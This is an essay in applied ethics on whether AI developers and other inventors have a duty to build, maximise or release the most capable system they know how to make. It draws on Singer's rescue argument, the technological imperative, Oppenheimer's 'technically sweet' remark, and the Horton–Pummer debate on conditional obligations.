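# Whether creators have a duty to build systems to the maximum capability they know how to reach

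## What would a duty to build the most capable system require?

People who know how to make a technology more powerful can build it to the limit of their knowledge, build a less powerful version, or build nothing. Whether that knowledge gives them a duty to go to the limit is an old question in the ethics of technology. Twentieth-century writers discussed it mostly in connection with weapons and industrial machinery. In 2025 and 2026 it returned in a dispute over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of faster development argue that people die while a useful system remains unbuilt, while opponents warn that a dangerous system could cause harms nobody could reverse.

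Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. The maximal system is the most capable one its makers know how to build with the resources they have. People disagree about whether it is also the system that does the most good. A limited system is a useful one that its makers deliberately build to be less capable than they could. Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or forgoing gains in capability, usually for safety.

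A hypothetical laboratory has three options. It can build nothing, build a limited system that should save 25,000 lives a year at negligible risk, or build a maximal system that should save 30,000 lives a year but has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. Much depends on how small p must be for the extra 5,000 lives a year to justify the risk, but several disagreements arise before that calculation.

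### Four separate claims

Someone who insists that the laboratory must build the maximal system probably has more than one of these claims in mind:

- A duty to build: the laboratory must build something.
- A duty to maximise: if the laboratory builds, it must build the maximal system.
- A duty to release: the laboratory must put into use whatever it has built.
- A burden of justification: anyone who limits capability must give a special reason for doing so, while anyone who extends it need not.

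Each of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose a virus now confined to animals might one day infect people. A vaccine maker could have a duty only to build a vaccine in advance. A modest vaccine would be enough, it could stay in a freezer until the virus infected people, and a regulator could cap its strength for ordinary reasons.

A duty to maximise can exist on its own. For example, an engineer is free to turn down a commission for a racing car, but an engineer who accepts it owes the client the fastest car that the budget and the rules allow. The client may still leave the car in a garage, and the sport's governing body may require smaller engines next season merely because it wants closer races.

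A chemist who discovers an antidote by accident had no duty to look for one and has no duty to perfect it, but may well have a duty to hand it over. Freedom of speech shows that restricting an activity can require justification even when nobody has a duty to engage in it. A censor must justify a ban, but nobody has to speak, speak as well as possible, or publish a diary.

The duty to maximise overlaps with the burden of justification, because a maker who owes the world the most capable system must justify building less. But the burden also falls on legislators and regulators, who don't build systems, and it determines only who has to make the argument. A maker can meet it by showing that p is too high.

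It is also far from obvious that those who favour restraint should bear the burden of proof. In *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the belief that technology has escaped human control, the political theorist Winner (1977) described a taboo in modern societies against any proposal to limit innovation. Even a National Academy of Sciences panel on the side effects of technology kept assuring its readers that it did not want to "curb or restrain" anything. This is evidence of where people put the burden, not of where it should lie. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) puts it on the builders. Klotz argues that a project to create artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the flexible, all-purpose intelligence of humans, needs a better defence than "we can, therefore we should". The argument relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty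 is no excuse for postponing precautions where harm may be serious or irreversible. Klotz infers from this that proponents must show the risks to be manageable, but does not infer a ban.

The precautionary principle gives the laboratory less guidance than it seems to, because building nothing also allows serious and irreversible harm, the 25,000 deaths a year that the limited system would have prevented. Precaution is a plausible reason to demand more evidence about the maximal system, but a much weaker reason to refuse the limited one.

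Here is how the claims sort the laboratory's options, if each one holds alone and nothing outweighs it:

| Claim | Build nothing | Build the limited system | Build the maximal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to build | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Duty to maximise | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Duty to release | Permissible | Permissible if released | Permissible if released |
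| Burden of justification | Needs a special reason | Needs a special reason | Needs no special reason |

A laboratory must build the maximal system only if it has both a duty to build and a duty to maximise. Even then, it could lock the system away unless it also had a duty to release it. In the row for the duty to maximise, the laboratory may save nobody but may not save 25,000 people a year at almost no risk. Philosophers disagree about whether a conditional obligation, which binds only those who choose to act, can permit the first and forbid the second.

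### How strong is the duty?

The table treats the claims as final verdicts, and most of them are easier to defend as something weaker.

A duty, in the ordinary sense, is something it would be wrong to leave undone without an adequate excuse. A pro tanto reason has weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. On almost any moral view, the 5,000 additional lives are a pro tanto reason to build the maximal system, and the chance of 100 million deaths is a pro tanto reason against it. So a defender of the duty to maximise has to show more than that extra capability would do some good, because that good could still be outweighed.

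Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good but goes beyond what duty requires, as when a doctor gives up a comfortable practice to work in an epidemic. If building life-saving systems is supererogatory, a laboratory deserves praise for building them but does nothing wrong if it builds none.

Some duties are stricter than others, and Kant called the strict ones perfect and the looser ones imperfect. A strict duty requires a specific act. For example, someone who has promised to repay a loan on Friday must repay it on Friday. A looser duty sets an aim and lets the agent decide when, how and how much to do. Most people think of charity this way, since everyone should help others to some extent but nobody has to give to every cause.

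A duty to build is fairly plausible if it leaves people some choice in how to meet it. The laboratory's staff ought to do something useful with their rare skills, but they could do that by working on malaria and building neither system. A duty to maximise is hard to make this flexible because it picks out a single system. In its conditional form, it lets the laboratory build nothing, but if the laboratory builds at all, it must build the most capable system it knows how to. This duty is unusually demanding, and its defenders need more than a general appeal to helping people.

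### Knowing how, building and releasing

The phrase "they know how to build it" leaves out two decisions. Creators who know how to build a system still have to decide whether to build it and, once it exists in a laboratory, whether to release it.

Winner gives an ancient example of how wide the gap between discovery and use can be. Hero of Alexandria had a primitive steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails, the basic elements of a railway. The engine remained a toy, and people used the cart only to wheel gods onto the stage in plays. Winner concedes that the gap has narrowed a great deal since then. Modern institutions take up inventions so quickly that the step from discovery to use looks automatic, but people still carry it out.

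Building a system and releasing it raise different considerations. Building exposes the makers and their neighbours to accidents, but it may teach the makers things they could learn in no other way, including how capable the system is and how large p is. Release extends the benefits and dangers to everyone else, and it may be impossible to reverse. A laboratory could therefore have good reason to build a system for study and equally good reason not to release it. But it may be unable to trust itself or its successors to keep the system unreleased, and that doubt counts against building it at all.

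### The technological imperative

A popular idea called the technological imperative ignores all these distinctions. The name covers two very different doctrines, the claim that whatever can be done will be done and the claim that it should be done.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the descriptive doctrine its best-known form. He wrote about "technique", a term that covers far more than machines. *The Sociology of Technique* (Elwell, 2026) summarises it as the rational methods that organisations develop to reach their goals as efficiently as the technology of the day permits. Ellul held that technique drives its own growth because each advance makes others possible. The internal combustion engine, for example, helped make the car and the submarine possible. He thought that once the necessary earlier advances exist, almost any competent person can take the next step.

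The best evidence for this is simultaneous discovery. Winner cites the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, who collected cases in which two or more people independently made the same invention at about the same time, including the telephone and photography. Werner Heisenberg concluded from the same pattern that the individual scientist is replaceable. He made this argument in 1945, after learning of the bombing of Hiroshima while interned with other German physicists. If Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, he said, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

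Winner takes Ellul seriously but finds several faults. Ellul merges science with technique and invention with its adoption, and he describes knowledge as growing in a straight line, though historians find conflict and sharp changes of direction. In Winner's reconstruction, technique inevitably expands by itself only if people everywhere are willing to seek out and use innovations, organised groups pursue them in every field, and there are existing techniques to combine. That willingness is an attitude, which people can change. Ellul himself allowed that events would take another course if people asserted themselves.

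Even if Ellul were right, a duty to build would not follow, because it makes little sense to tell people that they must bring about what will happen whatever they decide. Heisenberg's more modest point, that somebody else would have done it, leaves individuals free to decline, but it weakens both the case for building and the blame for it. If a rival would finish the same system a year later, the difference the laboratory's work makes (its counterfactual impact) is about one year of benefits, rather than all the lives the system would save.

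Winner's use of "technological imperative" is narrower than the popular one and easier to defend. He defines technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A country that decides to rely on cars needs factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Anyone who has chosen a means to an end has to supply whatever the means requires. Winner argues that these practical requirements become a moral standard over time, so that people who already depend on electricity see someone who objects to another power station as malicious or mad.

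However, this imperative applies only after a society has chosen to adopt a technology. A society whose hospitals run on electricity has to keep the power on, but that isn't a reason to adopt electricity in the first place, or to prefer the most powerful version of whatever comes next. The imperative is still useful as a practical warning, because a laboratory that releases a system may find a few years later that it can no longer realistically withdraw it.

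### "Can implies ought"

The normative doctrine is that being able to do something is a reason, or even a duty, to do it. Its slogan, "'can' implies 'ought'", comes from the subtitle of Hasan Ozbekhan's 1967 essay *The triumph of technology*. The System Development Corporation, a Californian military research and software company, issued the essay. Ozbekhan was its director of planning from 1963 to 1969, according to CNTI's short biography, *Hasan Özbekhan*.

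Ozbekhan was describing a predicament. As a remedy, he proposed in *The Triumph of Technology* that planners establish norms first and then assess what is feasible in light of them. On that approach, feasibility helps to sort through aims that people already have reason to hold, but does not provide those aims.

The slogan "can implies ought" reverses a principle that most moral philosophers accept, "ought implies can", which holds that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. A doctor has no duty to cure a disease for which no cure exists, and if someone discovers a cure, the doctor loses that excuse. *The Concept of Feasibility* observes that critics often reject political proposals on the same ground, that nobody could carry them out. But the reverse does not follow from the principle, just as the fact that all whales are mammals does not make all mammals whales. Learning how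 to build a more capable system makes a duty to build it possible, but some further reason is needed to establish that duty.

Taken literally, "can implies ought" is also incoherent. The laboratory can build the maximal system, build only the limited one, or build neither. The slogan would give it a duty to do each, but it cannot do all three. Anyone who uses the slogan to argue for the maximal system must add a reason for choosing that option, and the argument then depends on that reason rather than on the slogan.

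Samuel Florman, an engineer who wrote in defence of technology, offered such a reason. Ian Barbour, in the Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology*, reports Florman's view that "we have no choice but to press ahead". Florman argued first from compassion, saying that to turn away from technological change would be to declare ourselves satisfied with present levels of hunger and disease, and second that life without experiment would be dull. The appeal to compassion is a serious argument for a duty to build, but a much weaker one for a duty to maximise, since a laboratory that builds the limited system and saves 25,000 people a year is hardly satisfied with things as they are. Barbour replies that optimists dismiss the risks too quickly, because harm can take decades to show. Shipyard workers breathed asbestos in the early 1940s, and the rise in their death rates became evident only in the late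 1960s. A laboratory that set p at zero because nothing had yet gone wrong would make the same mistake.

The most famous remark in this area comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime project to build the atomic bomb: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He said this in 1954 at a hearing that led the Atomic Energy Commission to revoke his security clearance, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* recounts. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edition of the transcript, uses the remark as a heading.

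This remark is better evidence about motive than about principle, though people sometimes quote it as a principle. In a longer answer about the hydrogen bomb, which Winner quotes, Oppenheimer spoke only about developing the weapon and set aside whether to use it. He said that once he saw how to make it, it was clear that "one had to at least make the thing". He explained this by the appeal of the design, though "had to" sounds like duty. He called the 1949 programme, which he had advised against, "a tortured thing", and said it was still possible then to argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. By 1951, he said, the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The only change he mentioned between the two years was in how well the idea worked, which does not address any of the reasons for not wanting the bomb.

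## Does the power to do great good create a duty to use it?

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made a stricter argument than Florman's appeal to compassion. Almost everyone agrees that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argued that the same reasoning obliges people in rich countries to give far more than they do to people in danger of starving. He was writing about East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees.

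### The argument from rescue

Extended from donors to inventors, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death from hunger, disease and similar causes are bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so.
3. Some people know how to build a system that would prevent many deaths.
4. They can build it without giving up anything morally significant.
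5. Therefore they ought to build it.

Singer argued for two versions of the second step, and the numbered one is the weaker. The stronger version requires people to prevent something bad unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. Suppose the walker would lose a leg by saving the child. The weaker version wouldn't require the rescue, because a leg matters morally, but the stronger version would, because a leg matters less than a life. Singer asserted both but thought the weaker one was enough for his conclusion about famine.

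Both principles are narrower than they look. Singer pointed out that his principle obliges people to prevent bad things, but not to bring about good ones. It applies to a laboratory that could cure malaria, but not to one that could make films cheaper or raise the incomes of people who are already comfortable. So even if every step of the argument holds, it covers only part of the good a more capable system might do.

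### What changes when the rescuer is an inventor

Singer had already considered some of the differences between a pond and a distant emergency. He argued that distance makes no moral difference in itself, though it can make help harder to give. He also argued that it doesn't matter that other people could help. He imagined someone reasoning that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough for the refugees, so nobody owes more than £5. That would follow only if everyone actually gave. Researchers who know how to build a life-saving system therefore can't excuse themselves by pointing to five rival companies that could build it too. If the rivals really are building it, the researchers owe only what is still needed, as Singer accepted for people who give after others have given.

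Inventors are also less certain of success than the walker, who can see that the child is drowning and that wading in will work. A research team may spend ten years and produce nothing. Step 3 should therefore be that the system might prevent many deaths, and the reason to build it weakens as the chance of success falls. By the simplest calculation, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people is worth as much as the certainty of saving 100.

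Nobody can say who those 1,000 people are, either. In *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?*, the Oxford bioethicist Savulescu (2015) imagined a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If a cure comes a year late, 100,000 lives are lost, and "we just cannot see whose lives". Savulescu wanted less obstruction of good research but would keep ethical review. Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, would change the system more, by letting terminally ill patients set their own threshold of risk. He argues that review boards worry too much about the patient whom an experimental treatment visibly injures and too little about the unseen patient who dies waiting for it.

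Both writers are right that unseen deaths still count. But their cases are mostly medical trials, where the risk falls largely on patients who have consented to it. Building a system that could kill 100 million bystanders needs a different justification, because those people have not consented.

### A duty to do research

One of the best-known defences of a duty to unidentified people comes from the British philosopher John Harris, who argued in 2005 that people have a moral duty to support scientific research and, where necessary, to take part in it as volunteers. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (Chan and Harris, 2008) defends his two grounds for this duty. The first is rescue, since research can prevent serious harm, and people who could reasonably help to prevent a harm share responsibility when it happens. The second is fairness. Everyone benefits from past research, and someone who accepts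 those benefits without contributing a fair share to further research is like a passenger who pays 50p for a £10 ride.

Harris's volunteers mostly give up some time and comfort, but an inventor may give up a career. Still, the fairness argument has some force for inventors, because they use methods and findings that earlier scientists left them.

Iain Brassington, in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007), rejected Harris's arguments but did not deny that a duty to research might exist. In passages that Chan and Harris quote, he objected that people already pay for research through taxes and insurance, so they aren't free riders. He also argued that research is only one form of rescue, and that feeding the hungry may come first. Finally, he held that "the future always comes at a discount", because future pain, unlike present pain, doesn't hurt yet.

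Chan and Harris reply that people who have paid for a lifeguard must still help a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. When rescues compete, people have to set priorities, but they are still obliged to do research. The same reasoning applies to future harm. Someone who poisons a water supply has killed people even if the poison takes 200 years to act, and someone who knows that a child will probably drown tomorrow in an unfenced pool must put up the fence today. These examples are convincing. It is reasonable to discount a later rescue only for the chance that it will turn out to be unnecessary or won't work, and inventors already have to allow for that uncertainty.

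Moller (2006) pointed out, however, that if we count future lives equally and add a few fairly weak assumptions, it is hard to deny that we should sometimes withhold aid now and give it later. Moller aimed to explain this view rather than vindicate it. A laboratory might save more people by spending a year improving a system than by releasing it immediately, and on this view the people who would die during that year would count for no more than those saved later.

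Shapshay and Pimple make a different criticism in *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* (2007). They accept that research is valuable but argue that rescue and fairness support only an imperfect duty, which leaves people free to choose when, where and how they help. In their view, biomedical research has no special claim on people's help, so someone who gives blood, teaches refugees to read or works for a famine charity may have done enough without ever joining a trial.

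How much freedom this leaves depends on what an imperfect duty is. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* contrasts two readings of Kant. On the "rigorist" reading, nobody may pass up a chance to help others merely to pursue a nonmoral interest. On the "latitudinal" reading, which the paper defends, people sometimes may. If an engineer could work on a vaccine but spends the year building harpsichords because she prefers it, her choice is wrong on the rigorist reading but may not be on the latitudinal one.

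Chan and Harris concede quite a lot to Shapshay and Pimple. They admit that they can't say when research has gone far enough, compare the duty to giving to charity, and say that if others have already done the job, nobody has a duty to do more. Their standard is doing enough, which gives little support to a duty to do the most one can.

### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as a universal problem solver that could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He wrote that slowing AI down at all would cost lives, and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder".

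The word "prevented" presumably implies that somebody else wanted to build the system. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* took the sentence this way, as accusing anyone who impedes AI. It is less clear that Andreessen meant to accuse developers who decide not to build something themselves.

Failing to help is very different from preventing help. Suppose a swimmer is in trouble. One man on the beach could help but stays on his towel, while another grabs the lifeguard's arm and won't let go. The second man has done something much closer to killing, and if Andreessen's charge of murder applies to anyone, it applies to him. But a police officer who stops the lifeguard from driving a jeep across crowded sand also prevents a rescue, and nobody would call that murder. Regulators who block a system because it endangers bystanders resemble the officer,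 provided the danger is real.

A developer who declines to build resembles the man on the towel. Most people think the man behaves badly, but that drowning the swimmer would be worse. James Rachels challenged this distinction between killing and letting die with two cases, which *The withholding/withdrawing distinction in the end-of-life debate* discusses. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones comes in with the same plan, sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and stands by while the child drowns. Jones only lets the child die, but he seems no better than Smith.

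Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, conclude that the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it does not matter in itself. Chan and Harris likewise call failing to prevent harm "as morally reprehensible" as doing it. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that society should never sacrifice the welfare of research participants for collective benefit. Pearce similarly replies that Jonas ignored the people outside the trial who die while they wait.

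Rachels's cases support Andreessen's argument less than they seem to. The comparison between Smith and Jones works because both want the child dead, but a developer who abandons a project for fear of an accident has no such motive. Giving up the distinction between killing and letting die also makes it hard to explain why surgeons may not kill one healthy person whose organs would save two patients. Harris himself once described a lottery for choosing that person.

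Zhao (2026), in *Killing and letting die*, proposes a way to assign responsibility for a death without labelling the conduct as killing or letting die. A person is responsible if, without their act or omission and with the background held fixed, the same death would not have happened in the same way. The route from conduct to death must also be intelligible, with no freak accidents along it. On this test, a chemist who leaves a finished antidote in a freezer while a poisoned patient dies down the hall is responsible, because handing it over would have saved the patient.

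The test is much harder to apply to an AI system that was never built, because one has to assume that the project would have worked, that hospitals would have adopted the result, and that no rival would have built it first. Zhao's method is meant for deaths that people knew of or could reasonably foresee, and most deaths that unbuilt AI might have prevented are too speculative for that. But if a laboratory refuses to finish a cure and a regulator bans it, Zhao rejects the excuse, available to each, that its own decision made no difference. Both may still be responsible for the fact that the patient died.

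But if the consequentialists are right that the distinction has no weight, both unbuilt cures and catastrophes count for more. In the laboratory's case, a p of one in 20,000 means 5,000 expected deaths, which cancels the maximal system's whole advantage over the limited one for a year. People who keep the distinction have a further worry about the maximal system, because its makers would have helped to cause the catastrophe, whereas the 5,000 people lost to delay would have died of something else. On either view, Andreessen cannot count only the deaths from delay.

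### Those best able to help

A man on a beach who doesn't rescue a drowning person has a better excuse if he can't swim. Chan and Harris say that a duty must be proportional to the risks and burdens of carrying it out, and that a non-swimmer can contribute in other ways. By the same reasoning, strong swimmers have the least excuse for not helping. If duties fall on those best able to carry them out, the few people who can build systems at the limit of current knowledge have a responsibility that other people don't.

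The power to do good can plausibly create a duty to use it. When a passenger collapses on a flight, a doctor on board can't leave the matter to everyone else. But ability only helps to decide who should act once something needs doing, and doesn't settle what they should do. The doctor's skill is not a reason to perform the most ambitious operation she knows. Skilled builders are also best placed to find out how large the risk p is, so they have a special responsibility to investigate it as well as to provide the benefit.

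Chan and Harris add that one person's rescue can fulfill the duty for everyone, because the goal is to get the swimmer to shore and extra rescuers would get in each other's way. A researcher whose colleagues would do the same work equally well therefore has less reason to do it personally than one whom nobody could replace. This is somewhat uncomfortable, because people who work to learn a rare skill then lose the freedom to do something else.

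### No room for any other life

That discomfort grows with the number of useful things a skilled person could build. Pulling a child out of a pond takes a few minutes, but an engineer who finishes one life-saving system may already know how to start the next, and there could easily be more such work than one person can finish in a lifetime. A duty to build everything beneficial would leave no room for friendships, children or any occupation chosen only because it was interesting.

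Singer anticipated this and largely accepted it. He wrote that there is so much suffering that we ought to be "working full time" to relieve it, with some allowance for exhaustion making people less effective. He took this as a criticism of ordinary standards rather than of his argument. He also answered Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, who held that a moral code shouldn't be too demanding for ordinary people, because they might then stop complying with it altogether. Singer replied that what people are able and likely to do depends greatly on what those around them do and expect. He added that the worry concerns only what we should require of others, not what we ought to do ourselves.

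He is right that a duty can be real even if hardly anyone fulfils it, but that doesn't show that this one is. It is reasonable to think that people's projects and attachments matter morally, and the weaker of his two principles doesn't require anyone to sacrifice something that matters morally. If so, step 4 of the argument fails for someone who would have to give up most of their life, though it still holds for someone who would have to give up a weekend.

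The demandingness objection is much stronger for individuals than for companies. Staff may resign to spend more time with their children, but a laboratory has no family life to give up. Directors who have raised money and hired people to build medical systems can hardly object that saving lives would leave the company no time for anything else. They can say that the money is running out or that another project would save more people, which are good reasons but have nothing to do with demandingness.

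### From building something to building the most capable system

A duty to help is hardest to avoid when the technology already exists and costs almost nothing to use. *Health Technologies and Impermissible Delays* (Rosenqvist, Dustler and Brännmark, 2025) describes such a case. Digital breast tomosynthesis combines X-ray images from several angles into a layered picture of the breast, which shows tumours that a flat image can miss. In one randomised study, it detected 48% more cancers than ordinary digital mammography. Some clinics own machines that can do both but use them only for flat images.

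Rosenqvist and colleagues argue that these clinics have a duty to switch. They hold that a health technology must be used if it benefits patients and the reasons against it are too weak. They consider whether some of the extra tumours are harmless, so that treating them would cause needless suffering, but find the evidence for this weak. If they are right about that, waiting for conclusive proof is wrong.

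The clinics are in a very different position from an inventor with an idea. People who hold a finished, safe cure have something close to a strict duty to hand it over. Those who could complete one without much sacrifice have a strong reason to do so, and probably a duty if nobody else will. Someone who would have to devote a career to it has only a weighty pro tanto reason to do so, along with a looser duty to do something useful with rare skills.

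None of these reasons supports the maximal system in particular. Rosenqvist and colleagues measure a technology's benefit against what is already in use, rather than against doing nothing. A similar comparison considerably weakens the laboratory's case for the maximal system, which saves 30,000 people a year compared with building nothing but only 5,000 compared with the limited system. The limited system is safer and would save the other 25,000.

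The other 5,000 people matter just as much. If p were zero and the extra work were slight, the argument from rescue would apply to them too. But Singer's stronger principle applies only where the rescuer can act without "causing anything else comparably bad to happen", and the weaker one doesn't apply where acting would require any morally significant sacrifice. A real chance of 100 million deaths is morally significant, so the weaker principle creates no duty to build the maximal system unless p is negligible. Under the stronger principle, whether there is a duty depends on how the danger compares with the benefit.

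Supporters of speed can fairly object that no risk is ever zero. Harris made this point in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, a reply to Ingmar Persson and Savulescu. They had argued that faster scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of weapons of mass destruction more likely until people find effective ways to improve human morality. Harris answered that nobody can ensure safety and that waiting also does harm. He is right that requiring certainty would rule out almost everything, including the limited system. But Savulescu can consistently worry about delay in medicine and about speed in weapons science, since a drug trial that goes wrong may kill its volunteers, while a weapon may destroy a city. The child in the pond is such a clear case for rescue partly because wading in endangers nobody else.

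## If you build a system at all, must you build the best you can?

Wading into a pond to rescue someone requires little sacrifice. When a rescue would require a great sacrifice, most people think nobody has to attempt it, but many also think that anyone who does attempt it should do it properly. Applied to a laboratory, these views give the conditional duty to maximise, under which the laboratory need not build a system but must build the best it can if it does. Philosophers have debated duties of this kind for about a decade, mostly in connection with charity.

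### One child or two

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton imagined a building about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush both of her own arms, or save both children and suffer the same injury. It seems permissible for her to do nothing, because losing both arms is an enormous sacrifice, but it seems wrong to save only one, because she could save the other without any further sacrifice.

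These two judgments are hard to reconcile, as Pummer explains in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). Suppose the passer-by dislikes one of the children and is not going to save both. She can still do nothing, which is permissible, or save only one child, which is wrong. If she should choose a permissible act over a wrong one, she ought to let both children die. Horton called this the All or Nothing Problem.

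McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, describes a racist who could make a great sacrifice to save a white person alone or, with the same sacrifice, save both a white person and a black person. He refuses to save the black person. McMahan cannot believe that morality would then forbid him to save the white person. A laboratory that refuses to build the maximal system raises the same problem. If building the limited system is wrong and building nothing is permissible, it seems that the laboratory ought to build nothing and let 25,000 people a year die.

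### The same cost for a greater good

Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, generalize the judgment about saving one child into a principle they call Costless Good, which holds that nobody should make a sacrifice to achieve one good if the same sacrifice would achieve a greater one. From this they conclude that people who give to charity at all should choose the charity that would do the most good with the gift.

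Pummer had already defended a similar principle in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), using a case about two runaway trains. One is heading for one person and the other for a hundred. A bystander could stop either train, but not both, by putting an arm on the track. She doesn't have to give up an arm, but it seems wrong to give it up for the one person rather than the hundred. Unlike in Horton's case, the better choice is worse for somebody, because the one person isn't among the hundred.

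Not everyone starts with this intuition. Pummer asked at least three hundred people about the opposite view, that if it is up to you whether to donate money, it is also up to you where to donate it. About half found that view plausible.

McMahan thinks it matters whether a person chooses before or after running a risk. In a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, a woman enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. She acts wrongly because she has already run the risk and could now save the child without further sacrifice. But suppose the child and the bird are near different entrances and she has time to use only one. She must then choose before she runs any risk, and McMahan concludes that she may go in for the bird, though he admits this is counterintuitive.

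On this reasoning, a laboratory that finishes the maximal system and then disables part of it for no reason is harder to defend than one that chose a smaller design at the start. But Pummer's train example suggests that the order matters less than McMahan thinks. The bystander also chooses before she loses her arm, and saving the one person still looks wrong.

### If the laboratory won't build the best

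Horton's own solution depends on what the passer-by is willing to do. If she isn't willing to lose her arms for anyone, she may do nothing. If she is willing to lose them for one child, she must save both, and if she won't save both, she should at least save one.

Pummer finds two difficulties with Horton's view. Everyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on this view no such sacrifice ever goes beyond duty. The view is also oddly lenient towards the selfish, whereas Pummer writes that "presumably morality does not ask less of scrooges". If one company's directors were ready to pay for a life-saving project and another's never cared about it, and both companies cancelled it, Horton's view implies that only the first acted wrongly.

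Pummer prefers to reject the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". The step works in some cases. For example, if someone may say something nice or say nothing, but may not say something nasty, they should keep quiet if they won't be nice. Pummer's counterexample involves two buttons. One saves a hundred children, and the other saves the same hundred and another child's foot. Pressing either drops the person who presses it into a pit of red-hot coals. Nobody has to press a button, and it is wrong to press the one that needlessly lets a child lose a foot. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the better button that they must therefore let a hundred children die.

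Pummer says this person has a conditional permission to do the next best thing or nothing, given that they won't do the best thing. The same goes for the laboratory. People who believe it wrongly withholds the maximal system can criticise it for that, but can't conclude that it should withhold the limited one too.

Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains how a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. He separates reasons, which count in favour of an act, from prerogatives, which make an act easier to justify without making it any better. He gives Horton's case these illustrative weights:

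| | Do nothing | Save one | Save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On Muñoz's rule, an act is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. The reasons for saving two children outweigh the total for saving one, by 10 to 5, so saving one is wrong. They don't outweigh the total for doing nothing, which is 11, so doing nothing is permissible. But there is still more reason to save one child than to save none, by 5 to 1.

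In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz writes, "A right not to sacrifice doesn't entail a right to waste your sacrifice!" A laboratory can cite the cost of building to justify building nothing, but not to justify building a limited system if the maximal one would cost the same.

Many companies, however, expect to make money from what they build, so building is no sacrifice for them. Muñoz discusses another of Horton's principles, Costless Rescue, which says it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when doing so requires no sacrifice from anyone and violates no moral constraint. If the maximal system were safe and would pay for itself, this principle would require the laboratory to build it, even if the laboratory would otherwise build nothing. Muñoz notes that some people may reject Costless Rescue because donating bone marrow seems optional even when the donor is fully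 compensated. That is a good reason to hesitate about applying the principle to individuals, but it doesn't extend to companies, which have no bodies of their own to protect.

### Is good enough good enough?

Another approach is to deny that anyone has to do the best thing available, even when it requires no sacrifice. Michael Slote defended such a view, usually called satisficing, in the 1980s. It holds that an act is permissible if it is good enough. As Muñoz describes it, the standard for "good enough" can be absolute or depend on how good the other options are. If saving 20,000 people a year were good enough, the laboratory could choose either system.

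Satisficing fits the way people ordinarily build things. Nobody expects an engineer to design the best possible bridge, because improving a bridge takes time, money and steel. But Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing also permits gratuitously bad choices, and the objection is easiest to see where an improvement takes no extra resources. Imagine that the maximal system is finished and safe, and an engineer reduces its capability on a whim, so that 5,000 more people die each year. The system still saves 25,000 people a year, so a satisficer who requires it to save only 20,000 would have to say that the engineer did nothing wrong.

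Muñoz adds that satisficing can't account for Horton's case. If doing nothing is good enough, then saving one child, which is better, must be good enough too. A satisficer could raise the standard until saving one child falls short, but then doing nothing would also fall short, and anyone in the rescuer's position would have to sacrifice their arms.

Bradley's objection succeeds. "Good enough" is a sensible rule when looking for something better requires a sacrifice, and Costless Good already allows for that sacrifice.

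### Does everyone have to do the most good by default?

Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, argues that Horton and Pummer tacitly assume that people should do as much good as possible and are excused when the sacrifice is too great. Someone who rejects that assumption would start from the duties people have and the claims others have on them. On that approach, the passer-by who saves only one child does wrong because the other child has a claim to her help and she has no excuse for ignoring it, not because fewer lives are saved.

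Both explanations imply the same thing about the children, but they differ in how far the duty extends. If the duty rests on claims, it covers only people who have claims, and it may not always require saving the larger number. For readers who think it does rest on claims, Horton and Pummer offer a narrower principle, Costless Aid. It applies to badly off people whom one could help substantially, and it forbids making a sacrifice to meet weaker claims when the same sacrifice would meet weightier ones.

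The difference matters a great deal for capability, which covers every kind of task. Like Singer's principle, Costless Aid would cover patients whose cancers only the maximal system can diagnose, but nobody has a claim to catchier advertising jingles. Sinclair similarly holds, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, that we are much more likely to be required to prevent serious harm than to benefit people who are already well off. Pummer would accept an exception for bringing new people into existence, so his principle doesn't imply that a creator must make the best creatures possible.

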